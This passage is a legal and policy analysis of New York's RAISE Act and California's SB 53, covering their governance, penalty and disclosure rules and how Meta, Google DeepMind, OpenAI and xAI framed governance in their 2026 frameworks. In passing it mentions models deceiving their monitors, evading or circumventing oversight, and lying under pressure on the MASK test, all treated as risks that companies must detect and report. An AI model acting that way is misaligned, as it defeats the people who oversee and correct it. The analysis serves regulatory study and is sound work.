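New York added a registration system that California does not have. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. It must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially.

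The statement must give the company's names and addresses and identify its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, and many have no such owner. The rule will therefore reveal much more about a private laboratory with a few large investors than about a listed technology group.

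The company must also name a first, second and third point of contact. Section 1428 makes the point of contact "responsible for receiving inquiries relating to this article" from the new office or other government bodies. They are the only people the final law requires a company to name for dealings with the state over AI safety, but they do not take over the role of the designated senior personnel.

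Suppose Larch names a junior lawyer as its first contact. The head of product launches a model on 1 April without the written approval that Larch promised in its framework, and in May the state writes to ask about the launch. The lawyer receives the letter and passes it on, which is all that section 1428 makes her responsible for. She did not have to know about the launch in advance, check for approval or warn anyone, and she may have no right to see the safety team's files.

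The June text would have required Larch to have a senior person responsible for ensuring compliance. Even if that person had been weak or badly informed, the missed approval would have been a failure at their job, and the state could have asked what they had done to prevent it. The state can still ask Larch's contact that question, but she can truthfully answer that prevention was never her responsibility.

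The public will not know who the contacts are, either, because the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed statements but may not include the contacts' details. Under the June text, readers of the protocol would have seen at least the position of the person in charge. The contacts are still useful to the state, because an official with an urgent question will know whom to call and will have two more people to try if the first doesn't answer.

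After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement or to correct false information in it. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, though other penalties may apply.

### The office and its rules

The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank and insurance regulator, and reports to the department's superintendent. Large frontier developers fund it. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

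The office receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Unlike in California, a company needs the office's agreement to depart from the normal three-month schedule for those summaries.

The deadline for reporting incidents may also affect how companies organise themselves. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. An engineer who finds that a model has been deceiving its monitors cannot leave the matter for a committee that meets every two weeks. Davis Wright Tremaine advise companies to set up internal procedures for telling an ordinary bug from a reportable incident. The law doesn't require such a procedure, but a company without one will struggle to meet the deadline.

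Section 1429 gives the office a power that no California agency has under SB 53. The office may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed", and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The law's examples of such requirements include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office.

The office could use this power to settle much of the argument about what "in detail" means. It might require every framework to state who can approve a release, who can stop one, and who each of them reports to. That would be a publication requirement, and Larch could no longer leave this information out.

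The office is much less likely to be able to bring back the designated officer by rule. A requirement to appoint someone is not a reporting or publication requirement, and the final law contains no duty to appoint for such a rule to implement. A company would also point out that the legislature had repealed that requirement. The department's cybersecurity regulation already requires banks and insurers to designate a chief information security officer, but the department would need a new statute to require the same of AI companies.

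In May 2026, Gounardes tried to restore another part of the original bill by introducing a bill on third-party verification of companies' compliance with the law (New York State Senate, 2026).

### Employees who see a problem

The final law does not require any internal channel for employees' reports, although it copies much else from SB 53. Bores's point about existing labour law addresses only part of this gap. A law against retaliation protects an engineer who reports a missed approval, but it does not require the company to let him report anonymously, tell him what it has done in response, or pass his report to the directors.

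An engineer at Larch could use the state's reporting system, which the law opens to the public. But that system is for critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. A launch without a promised approval is not such an incident if nothing goes wrong. The office must review reports from companies and "may" review those from the public.

A large developer covered by both laws has to run a channel because California requires one. New York's officials cannot enforce that requirement, and if California repealed it, New York's law would not require a channel.

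### Penalties at each stage

The March 2025 bill tied its penalties to the total cost of the computing power a company had used to train all its frontier models. The later texts used fixed amounts:

| | March 2025 bill | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | up to 5 percent of computing cost | up to $10 million | up to $1 million |
| Each later violation | up to 15 percent of computing cost | up to $30 million | up to $3 million |
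| Court orders | yes | yes | no provision |

The March and June limits were the same for a company with $200 million in computing costs, since 5 percent of that is $10 million and 15 percent is $30 million. The June limits were higher for companies that had spent less and lower for those that had spent more. A company with $1 billion in computing costs could have owed up to $50 million for a first violation under the March bill. Under the final law, it can owe up to $1 million.

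The final law sets $1 million as a maximum fine, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at $1 million". The Attorney General can seek a penalty for the same four kinds of violation as in California, and likewise does not have to show harm.

New York's higher limit for repeat violations matters most for promises that a company has to keep at every release. Suppose Larch launches four models in a year without the written approvals it promised, and a court treats each launch as a separate violation. The maximum penalty would be $10 million in New York ($1 million + 3 × $3 million) and $4 million in California. Because Larch uses the same framework in both states, both Attorneys General could sue over the same launches, for a total of up to $14 million.

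Neither state's law expressly allows the Attorney General to ask a court to make Larch follow its framework. New York's Attorney General may still be able to get such an order under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, because the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place. That older law allows courts to stop a business from breaking the law repeatedly. Four launches without approval might count as repeated violations, but a single one probably would not.

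## What was dropped, what was kept, and why

The table compares the four texts as they appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 (2025) | Final RAISE Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
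| Responsible officer | senior personnel | senior personnel, designated in the protocol | none; company describes its internal governance | none; company describes its internal governance in detail |
| Officer's signature | yearly, chief technology officer or above | none | none | none |
| Audit of internal controls | yearly, by an outsider | none | none | none |
| Description of decision procedures | when to shut a model down; how to change the protocol | none | how the company reviews safety evidence before release or extensive internal use; how it updates the framework | the same, in detail |
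| Publication | protocol and audit report, with redactions | protocol, with redactions | framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | the same |
| Duty to follow one's own document | yes, but a fine only for harm or imminent risk | must "implement" it; up to $10 million, then $30 million | must "comply with" it; up to $1 million | must "comply with" it; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
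| Staff reports to directors | every quarter | none | every quarter | none |

By 2026, lawmakers had dropped the requirements for an officer, a signature and an audit, but every version had kept the publication requirement. The later laws require more on release decisions than SB 1047 did.

New York's June 2025 text kept the officer requirement but not the signature or audit requirements, so a bill could include one of the three without the others.

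### Bargaining after the veto

If bargaining produced the final laws, they should have lost the clauses that companies fought and kept the ones companies ignored. The signature and the audit, both of which companies attacked in 2024, fit this well. Wiener never revived the signature, and in September 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee put the removal of the audit first in its list of concessions to opponents. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* likewise concludes that California's political process rejected mandatory audits. Before Newsom signed SB 53, the law firm Fisher Phillips reported that analysts thought he was more likely to accept it because it replaced prescriptive mandates with standardised disclosure.

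Objections from industry and the governor don't explain every choice. SB 53 omits the duty to designate senior personnel, although no objection to it appears in the main industry letters or the veto message. That duty was already missing when Wiener added safety protocols to the bill in July 2025, two months before the last round of negotiations with the governor's staff. SB 53 still requires monthly updates to employees who report problems, a requirement that business groups opposed. The duty of developers to comply with their own documents became stricter over the summer, although Anthropic, at least, had accepted a similar duty a year earlier.

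A looser version of the explanation is more plausible. SB 1047 had a reputation for being harsher than its text. Fisher Phillips, for instance, lists strict liability among its features, although the bill's central duties required reasonable care. If Senator Wiener wanted the successor to survive, he had reason to drop anything that resembled the old bill, whether or not anyone had objected to it. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits the dates.

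### No agreed best practice

Several critics of SB 1047 argued that the science of AI safety was too young for detailed rules. Legislators who agreed would probably have dropped any requirement that depended on a standard of good safety work and kept the rest. Consistent with this, they let companies choose their own tests and thresholds.

The legislature removed the July 2025 audit clause. Auditors had no agreed standard for judging whether a model was safe, but the clause mainly required them to check whether a company had followed its own protocol, so the missing standard does not fully explain the removal.

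Immature science can't explain why the officer requirement was dropped, because a company can appoint an officer before the science is settled. New York has required banks and insurers to appoint a cybersecurity officer since 2017, even though cybersecurity threats also change every year. SB 53 itself requires companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which assumes that such practices exist.

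### Copying what leading companies did

Both legislatures found that the major developers had already made published frameworks a best practice. If the laws copied existing practice, they should contain what those companies had in common. In 2024, each had published a document with thresholds, tests and some internal procedure, but their governance structures differed. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that made recommendations to its leadership. SB 53's phrase "internal governance practices" covers both arrangements, and copying existing practice explains that wording better than any of the other accounts.

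It explains less well why the officer requirement was dropped. Both companies could also have met a "senior personnel" requirement, since Anthropic already had such a person and OpenAI could have designated the head of its group. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had also promised to assign roles and responsibilities.

Elsewhere, SB 53 goes beyond copying existing practice. The findings include no voluntary precedent for sending a state agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, or for passing employees' reports to directors every quarter. Brookings points out that putting existing practice into law is also meant to level the playing field. A company that already keeps its promises gains when its rivals have to keep theirs. That is a reason to make frameworks compulsory, but not a reason to require a description rather than an appointment.

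### Uniformity between states

New York, which legislated second, copied California, as we would expect if its lawmakers wanted uniform rules. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* predicted that the amendments would leave the two states "largely converged" on one framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to check whether their existing governance documents will also meet New York's requirements.

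A desire for uniformity can't explain why California left an officer requirement out of SB 53. New York's legislature had passed one 26 days before Wiener added safety protocols to the bill on 8 July 2025, and a sponsor who cared mainly about uniformity would have copied it.

New York also did not have to drop the officer requirement to be consistent with California. DLA Piper (2025) compared the June text with SB 53 and thought the required documents were similar enough that a company could adapt one to satisfy the other. Larch, the hypothetical developer, would have had to add a line designating its head of safety. New York's final law keeps differences that will burden companies far more than that line, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a registration system. If uniformity had been the overriding aim, New York would also have adopted California's quarterly reports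 to directors.

### Legal risk

Legislators who feared a court challenge would have moved towards the kind of clause that courts are most likely to uphold. Disclosure sounds like the safer choice because it leaves companies free to organise themselves as they like. But a disclosure rule also compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts apply one of three tests:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a law dictates the content of speech. The state must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass.
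- Intermediate scrutiny applies to most rules on commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a transaction.
- A lenient test, from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, applies when the state compels commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The rule need only be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

#### X Corp. v. Bonta

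In 2022 California passed AB 587, a transparency law for large social media companies. Twice a year they had to tell the Attorney General whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. They also had to describe their policies on those categories and report how many posts they had flagged and removed. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information risked penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), challenged the law in court.

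The trial judge applied the *Zauderer* test and refused to block the law, reasoning that companies only had to report policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision on 4 September 2024. Judge Smith (2024) wrote for a three-judge panel in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the reports on content categories were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, companies had no economic motive for making them, and they would reveal a company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

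California argued that AB 587 was only a transparency measure. Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" He reasoned that if any disclosure about a business counted as commercial, a state could make a platform publish its managers' political affiliations under a lower standard of review. The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the state did not argue that the law could survive it. Smith suggested narrower alternatives, such as requiring a company to disclose whether it moderates a category of content without requiring it to define that category.

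AB 587 also required companies to describe how they enforced their rules, including when automated systems passed a case to a human reviewer. The panel did not decide whether requiring these plain descriptions of procedure was constitutional, and that question matters a good deal for governance clauses.

New York is in a different circuit, so *X Corp.* doesn't bind its courts. But the judge in a New York case, *Volokh v. James*, also applied strict scrutiny to a law of this type, as the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) notes in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*. That case was on appeal when he wrote.

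#### What this means for a frontier AI framework

Larch's framework has to include both facts about the company and judgements on subjects that experts dispute. "The head of safety must approve each release in writing" is a fact, while "A model is too dangerous to release if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known pathogen" is a judgement. Under *X Corp.*, Larch has a fair argument against having to publish the judgement, and a much weaker one against having to publish the fact.

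Even requiring a company to disclose facts carries some legal risk. A court might refuse to treat a framework as commercial speech because, like the reports AB 587 required, it is not an advertisement. The state might argue that SB 53's loose wording lets a company describe the approach it already has, but this would not help much. Smith considered a similar feature of AB 587 and found that it did not decide the question.

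The state would have better arguments than it had against X Corp. A framework concerns the safety of the company's own product, so it is closer to the retail warnings that the Ninth Circuit has treated as commercial speech. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest. The state would have more trouble showing that the law is narrowly tailored, because SB 53 already lets companies report some risks confidentially to a state agency, and Larch could ask why the rest must be public.

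#### Later challenges

The closest later parallel involves California's climate disclosure laws. SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million in revenue to report publicly on their climate-related financial risks. They must also describe steps to mitigate those risks, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate Related Risk Reporting Requirements*. Its companion law, SB 253, requires larger companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Business groups sued, arguing that both laws compel speech on controversial policy matters, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025).

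*Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) calls the Ninth Circuit's ruling of 9 November 2026 a partial victory for the plaintiffs, who include the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber had also asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The panel held that requiring the risk reports, and figures for emissions elsewhere in a company's chain of suppliers and customers, probably violates the First Amendment.

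That makes SB 53 harder to defend, because a frontier AI framework resembles the climate-risk report. In both, a company above the same revenue threshold describes a serious risk and what it is doing about it. The governance requirement looks more secure because it concerns the company's own organisation, just as the emissions figures that survived concern its own operations.

The Ninth Circuit is also considering a challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument that transparency for the public is "an important governmental interest". A federal judge refused to temporarily block the law, and xAI asked the appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November 2026.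 Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. Because AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts, a win for xAI would threaten SB 53 more than the climate ruling does.

#### Whether an officer would have been riskier

A duty to appoint an officer compels conduct, and Larch could comply without publishing anything. Courts normally uphold such rules for business if they have any rational basis. SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act in effect also required companies to publish the designation, but a job title is about as factual as a disclosure can be. The appointment duty is therefore safer from a First Amendment challenge than the required description that replaced it.

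SB 53 also makes its governance duties depend on the published framework, the document most exposed to legal challenge. The law has a severability clause, so if a court struck down the passages on risk, it would normally keep the rest. But if the whole duty to publish a framework were struck down, a company would have no framework to comply with, whereas a free-standing duty to appoint someone would survive.

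The possibility of federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law, might be a slight reason to prefer disclosure rules to internal governance rules. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Trump's later National Policy Framework for AI calls for overriding state laws that regulate "AI development". A rule about who runs safety inside a laboratory arguably fits that description better than a rule about publishing documents. But the federal government may also challenge disclosure rules as compelled speech.

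Fear of the courts therefore doesn't explain the overall change well. *X Corp.* had been decided ten months before Wiener rewrote SB 53, and both states still moved towards compelled speech. That fear might help explain why the signed statement was dropped, since it required an officer to forecast how much harm a model could do. But SB 53 makes companies publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, which raises the same problem.

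### Which explanation fits which clause

Bargaining probably led to the removal of the audit requirement and kept the signature requirement from being restored. New York dropped its officer requirement to match California, although it could have matched California without doing so. The best explanation for the breadth of the replacement clause is that leading companies are structured in different ways.

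California's removal of the duty to appoint a responsible officer is the hardest change to explain. Probably nobody cared enough about the clause to keep it. Companies had not attacked it, the sponsors' allies fought for other things, and Wiener was putting together a bill about transparency, where the duty looked out of place. If so, the legislature never decided that a responsible officer was a bad idea.

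### Whether a description is enough

Critics object that the final laws leave no individual answerable when a company launches a model without the approval it promised. A person designated as answerable would expect investigators to ask her about the launch, so she would have a reason to object in writing beforehand. Her objection would make it riskier for the head of product to go ahead.

Stanford Law School's analysis describes what SB 53 provides as "disclosure of intentions" and rates it no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles. The ratings are less informative about internal governance than they seem. The law scores badly on governance because California created no dedicated regulator, and it gets zero for explainability and for data stewardship, which are largely irrelevant to a law about catastrophes. "Disclosure of intentions" also omits the penalty for breaking a framework.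 But the phrase is accurate for a company that writes only intentions into its framework, which the penalties encourage companies to do.

Defenders can cite a respectable theory from Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), whose *Management-Based Regulation* studied rules that make companies plan for a risk themselves, as food safety law does. They argued that such rules suit industries in which companies differ a good deal and regulators can't easily measure results. Frontier AI meets both conditions.

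Some evidence suggests that planning rules can work. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Lori Bennear, 2007) found that factories in American states that required pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases by more than factories elsewhere. However, those factories had to report their releases every year, so outsiders could see whether the plans worked. It is harder to tell whether an AI company's plans work, because a company that has avoided a catastrophe so far may have been careful or lucky.

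Brookings adds that disclosure builds the evidence later regulation will need. Customers may also apply pressure. Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask AI vendors whether they comply with such frameworks, and expects vendors' documents to mirror SB 53's disclosures. The critics' best reply is that evidence has to be comparable to be useful. If one company describes a veto and another a culture of responsibility, a legislator learns little about which works. Brookings itself asks whether the reports will "drift toward boilerplate".

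The defenders' main complaint about fixed structures is that they turn into formalities. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) showed that American employers responded to civil rights law by creating offices and grievance procedures, partly to look compliant. This supports the complaint, since companies could also appoint officers for show. But Edelman traced the behaviour to laws that were vague about what compliance meant, so her finding is also a reason to worry about the phrase "internal governance practices".

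#### New York's cybersecurity officer

The cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services, 23 NYCRR 500, requires banks, insurers and other licensed firms to designate a qualified chief information security officer. The officer oversees the security programme and reports to the board in writing at least once a year. Since amendments in 2023, the officer and the highest-ranking executive must both sign a yearly filing in which the firm either certifies material compliance or admits to failures. These requirements resemble SB 1047's combination of a designated officer and a required signature.

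The department's cases offer some support to both sides. In 2020 it brought charges against First American, a title insurer that had left customers' documents exposed on its website for months after its own testers found the flaw. First American had a chief information security officer, but according to the charges, that officer said the missing controls were not the information security department's responsibility. The company settled for $1 million in 2023.

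Robinhood Crypto, a trading company, paid $30 million in 2022 over failures in its controls on money laundering and cybersecurity. The department objected that its chief compliance officer reported to the director of product operations, which is almost the same arrangement as at Larch. It also found that the company had wrongly certified its compliance. Because the rules required a compliance officer and a signed certificate, the regulator had something definite to check, and it went on to examine whether the officer had any real standing in the company.

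So a firm can appoint an officer in name only, as defenders of disclosure say, but a regulator can detect that and penalise it. The department can do so largely because it has the power to inspect the firms it licenses. The final RAISE Act does not expressly give the new AI office a similar power. Enforcement cases also over-represent failures, so they can't show whether firms with a designated officer suffer fewer breaches.

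#### The federal rule on describing cybersecurity

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, took the other approach in July 2023. Its rule requires companies to describe their cybersecurity governance in their annual reports but doesn't require them to appoint anyone. The description must be fairly precise, covering how the board oversees the risk, which management positions or committees are responsible, what relevant expertise those people have, how they learn of incidents and whether they report to the board.

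A company could not answer the SEC's questions by saying that it "maintains appropriate governance". If it had nobody in charge of cybersecurity, investors would see a gap where its competitors name a position. The SEC therefore gets some of the effect of an officer requirement without imposing one. SB 53, by contrast, requires a company to describe only how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices".

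The evidence on how well such descriptions discipline companies is indirect. In October 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security for fraud over statements about the company's security. The statements preceded the new rule, and the SEC sued under older securities law. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York let the case proceed over a detailed statement on the company's website about passwords and access controls. He dismissed the claims about press releases and blog posts that praised its security in general terms, finding that no reasonable investor would rely on them. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

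SolarWinds got into trouble for the specific statement and not for the vague ones. Critics of SB 53 worry about this incentive to be vague. Precise questions reduce it because a company can no longer choose how specific to be. Unlike SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, the SEC's rule doesn't require a company to follow the arrangement it describes. If New York's office used its rulemaking power to require companies to answer questions like the SEC's in their frameworks, a company that departed from its answers could owe a penalty.

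## What developers published about their governance in 2026

SB 53 lets each company decide what to put in its framework, so the published frameworks are the best evidence of what a duty to describe one's governance achieves. Five large American developers have published one:

- Anthropic: *Frontier Compliance Framework*, 19 December 2025
- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, 8 April 2026
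- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, 17 April 2026
- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, 28 May 2026
- xAI (2026): *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 30 June 2026

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's framework covers how it evaluates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to a safety incident.

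METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including Microsoft and Amazon. Both pass SB 53's revenue test, so they need a framework only if they have trained a large enough model.

### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one document to comply with the law and another that sets out the company's own safety policy. The company policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When it published its compliance document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

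Most of OpenAI's governance detail is in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework's chapter on responsibility is less than a page long and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how the company governs deployment. Under that process, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can override them. The board's Safety and Security Committee "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action", according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

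The split matters because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has designated only the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. In it, OpenAI promises a written justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but only "as available and appropriate". If OpenAI's leadership released a model without consulting the group, the Attorney General could argue that the reference to the appendix makes the appendix part of the framework. OpenAI could reply that the reference only tells readers where to find more information, and it is hard to say who would win.

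OpenAI would still have to be careful about what it says in the Preparedness Framework, because SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to any document. Companies also have a fair reason to keep two documents, since they might delete promises the law doesn't require if every voluntary promise carried a possible $1 million penalty. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's framework, a member of the research organisation GovAI nevertheless considers the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single document.

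### What the frameworks contain

The table compares the four frameworks published between April and June 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses risk | staff, with recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group | staff, with outside experts "as needed" | staff from several disciplines; the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk set the risk level | nobody named |
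| Who approves a release | nobody named; refers to the Preparedness Framework | "the appropriate governance function" | either of those two officers in one passage, the Chief AI Officer in another | nobody named |
| Who can overrule whom | not stated; refers to the Preparedness Framework | not stated | the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director | not stated |
| What reaches the board | material changes to the framework | "corporate governance bodies" review the framework | general oversight of product and regulatory compliance | not stated |
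| Who is responsible for compliance | a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC | nobody named | the Director, under the Chief AI Officer | unnamed "risk owners" |
| How staff raise concerns | reporting of incidents | not stated | anonymous reports, under a protocol still in development | reporting of incidents |
| Internal use | covered "in some cases" | review before some "high-risk" uses | regular risk assessments | no separate rule |
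| Redaction | no rule | no rule | allowed in reports on models, with reasons | no rule |

#### Release decisions

Meta is the only one of the four developers to identify the officers who assess and approve its models. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk set each model's risk level before the company adds safeguards. Once the safeguards are in place, they can approve the model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards.

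Meta describes the final decision on deployment in two ways. In its account of the process, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director can approve a deployment, but in its section on accountability, the Chief AI Officer must approve it. If the Director approved a launch alone, Meta could cite the first passage in its defence, and the Attorney General could cite the second against it.

The Director isn't independent either, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director. The Chief AI Officer must also provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work. If the Chief AI Officer also runs Meta's model development, as the title suggests, the arrangement resembles the one at Larch, the hypothetical developer whose head of safety reported to the head of product. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't give anyone a specific power to overrule the Chief AI Officer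 on safety grounds.

Google DeepMind devotes three sentences to governance. It says it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with clearly allocated responsibilities, and that it uses legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. The GovAI reviewer objects that readers can't tell who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

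That section is only a little better than "Larch maintains appropriate governance", the vaguest of the three sentences Larch's lawyers considered. Google would break its promise if it had no safety reviews, but probably not if it ignored their results.

Google makes a firmer commitment elsewhere in the document. If a model has reached one of Google's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the company will make it generally available only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. An investigator with access to the files could check whether that decision came before the release. But because Google doesn't identify the function, it has considerable freedom to decide afterwards whose approval counted.

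xAI has a two-sentence governance section that is almost identical to a passage OpenAI had published a month earlier. Both companies maintain structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and carry out "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". xAI also repeats OpenAI's statement that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a risk. OpenAI's framework contains tables of such tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. xAI's contains none.

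The borrowing suggests that disclosure can fail when a company uses a rival's framework to find out how little it needs to write. Legislators hoped that companies would instead compare frameworks and compete on safety.

#### Responsible offices and the board

OpenAI's framework says that OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53. This adds very little, since the law already holds the company responsible. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to designate senior people to be responsible for compliance.

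Several OpenAI officers, including the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Compliance Officer, may propose changes to the framework. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The framework doesn't require anyone to send the committee safety evidence about a particular model, although under the Preparedness Framework the committee receives information about decisions.

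Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk comes closest to the designated senior personnel of SB 1047. The Director is responsible for carrying out risk assessments and safeguards, producing the public reports and updating the framework. SB 53 did not require Meta to create or name such a post, but because Meta described it in its framework, Meta has to follow that description until it publishes a change.

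#### Staff concerns

SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting channel for certain employees, regardless of what the company writes in its framework. Meta describes such a channel in the most detail. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Meta also promises to protect all employees who report breaches in good faith, a broader group than the statute covers.

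All these reports go to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks that the Chief AI Officer approved a launch improperly would therefore report to the person they are accusing. SB 53 keeps accused officers out of the quarterly briefings, but Meta's description contains no similar exception. In April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect, Meta wrote that it was still "developing" the protocol, though it already had a general whistleblower policy.

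OpenAI and xAI mention employees only as a possible source of information about incidents, and Google doesn't mention a reporting channel. All three companies may well have channels that meet the law, but they haven't included them in the frameworks they must follow.

#### Internal use

Google DeepMind reviews "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to build internal security systems or automate AI research. It requires this review only when the model has reached certain thresholds for speeding up AI research or evading oversight. Google doesn't require it for models that could help someone build a weapon, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop misuse by its own staff.

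OpenAI applies its framework to internal use "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight, but doesn't specify which cases. Meta will regularly assess the risks and send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate", although SB 53 requires those summaries on a fixed schedule. xAI promises to use a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it has no separate procedure for internal use. Its framework is arguably incomplete, because SB 53 lists internal use as a separate subject.

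#### Redactions

Companies can withhold more by omitting information than by redacting it, because SB 53 requires them to explain redactions. Google did not name the body that approves releases, so it has no redaction to explain. If it had included the name and redacted it, it would have had to explain why, as far as it safely could.

Meta is relatively open about what it withholds. It says it left out the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. It also promises to explain redactions in its reports on individual models, as far as that is safe.

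### What the law added

xAI (2025) published its last framework before SB 53 on 20 August 2025, and xAI (2025) issued its first SB 53 version at the end of December. The two are similar enough that the additions stand out:

- xAI adopted the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In August it had focused on events with more than 100 deaths.
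- It added references to national and international standards, the first of the ten subjects in SB 53.
- It listed some of its protections against theft of model weights, another of the subjects.
- It changed the heading "Responsibility for Risks" to "Governance Approach".
- It stated that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously. In August it had only promised to allow this in future.

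Most of these changes closely follow the statute's list. The new heading made little difference because the company already had "risk owners", but the statement about anonymous reports was more useful.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the last version before SB 53, appeared on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the law. It had no governance section, so the law may have led Google to add its three sentences on governance. But the February 2025 version was more informative than either later version. It named three councils that could approve the company's plans for dealing with a dangerous model, as the Future of Life Institute recorded. By September Google had replaced the names with "the appropriate governance function". SB 53 can't have required that change because it was not yet law, though the legislature had already passed the bill and Google's lawyers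 presumably knew what was in it.

Meta's framework improved the most. Its earlier version left release decisions to a "leadership team" whose membership the Future of Life Institute found unclear. In the new version, Meta names two offices and promises that each public report on a model will describe the internal process that recommended its release. Meta included such an account in its report on the Muse Spark Contemplating model, although SB 53 doesn't require a separate one for each decision. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the framework, attributed the changes to the demands of more advanced models.

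The European Union also influenced these documents. OpenAI's framework serves as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI's June version takes much of its terminology from the same code and no longer mentions the Californian law by name. OpenAI promises to draw up a corrective plan if it finds that it has departed from the EU code, but it makes no such promise about SB 53.

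### Commitments that companies removed

xAI dropped two of its clearest commitments in June 2026. In both August and December 2025, xAI had said it would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was lenient, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have passed. But anyone with the test results could have checked both.

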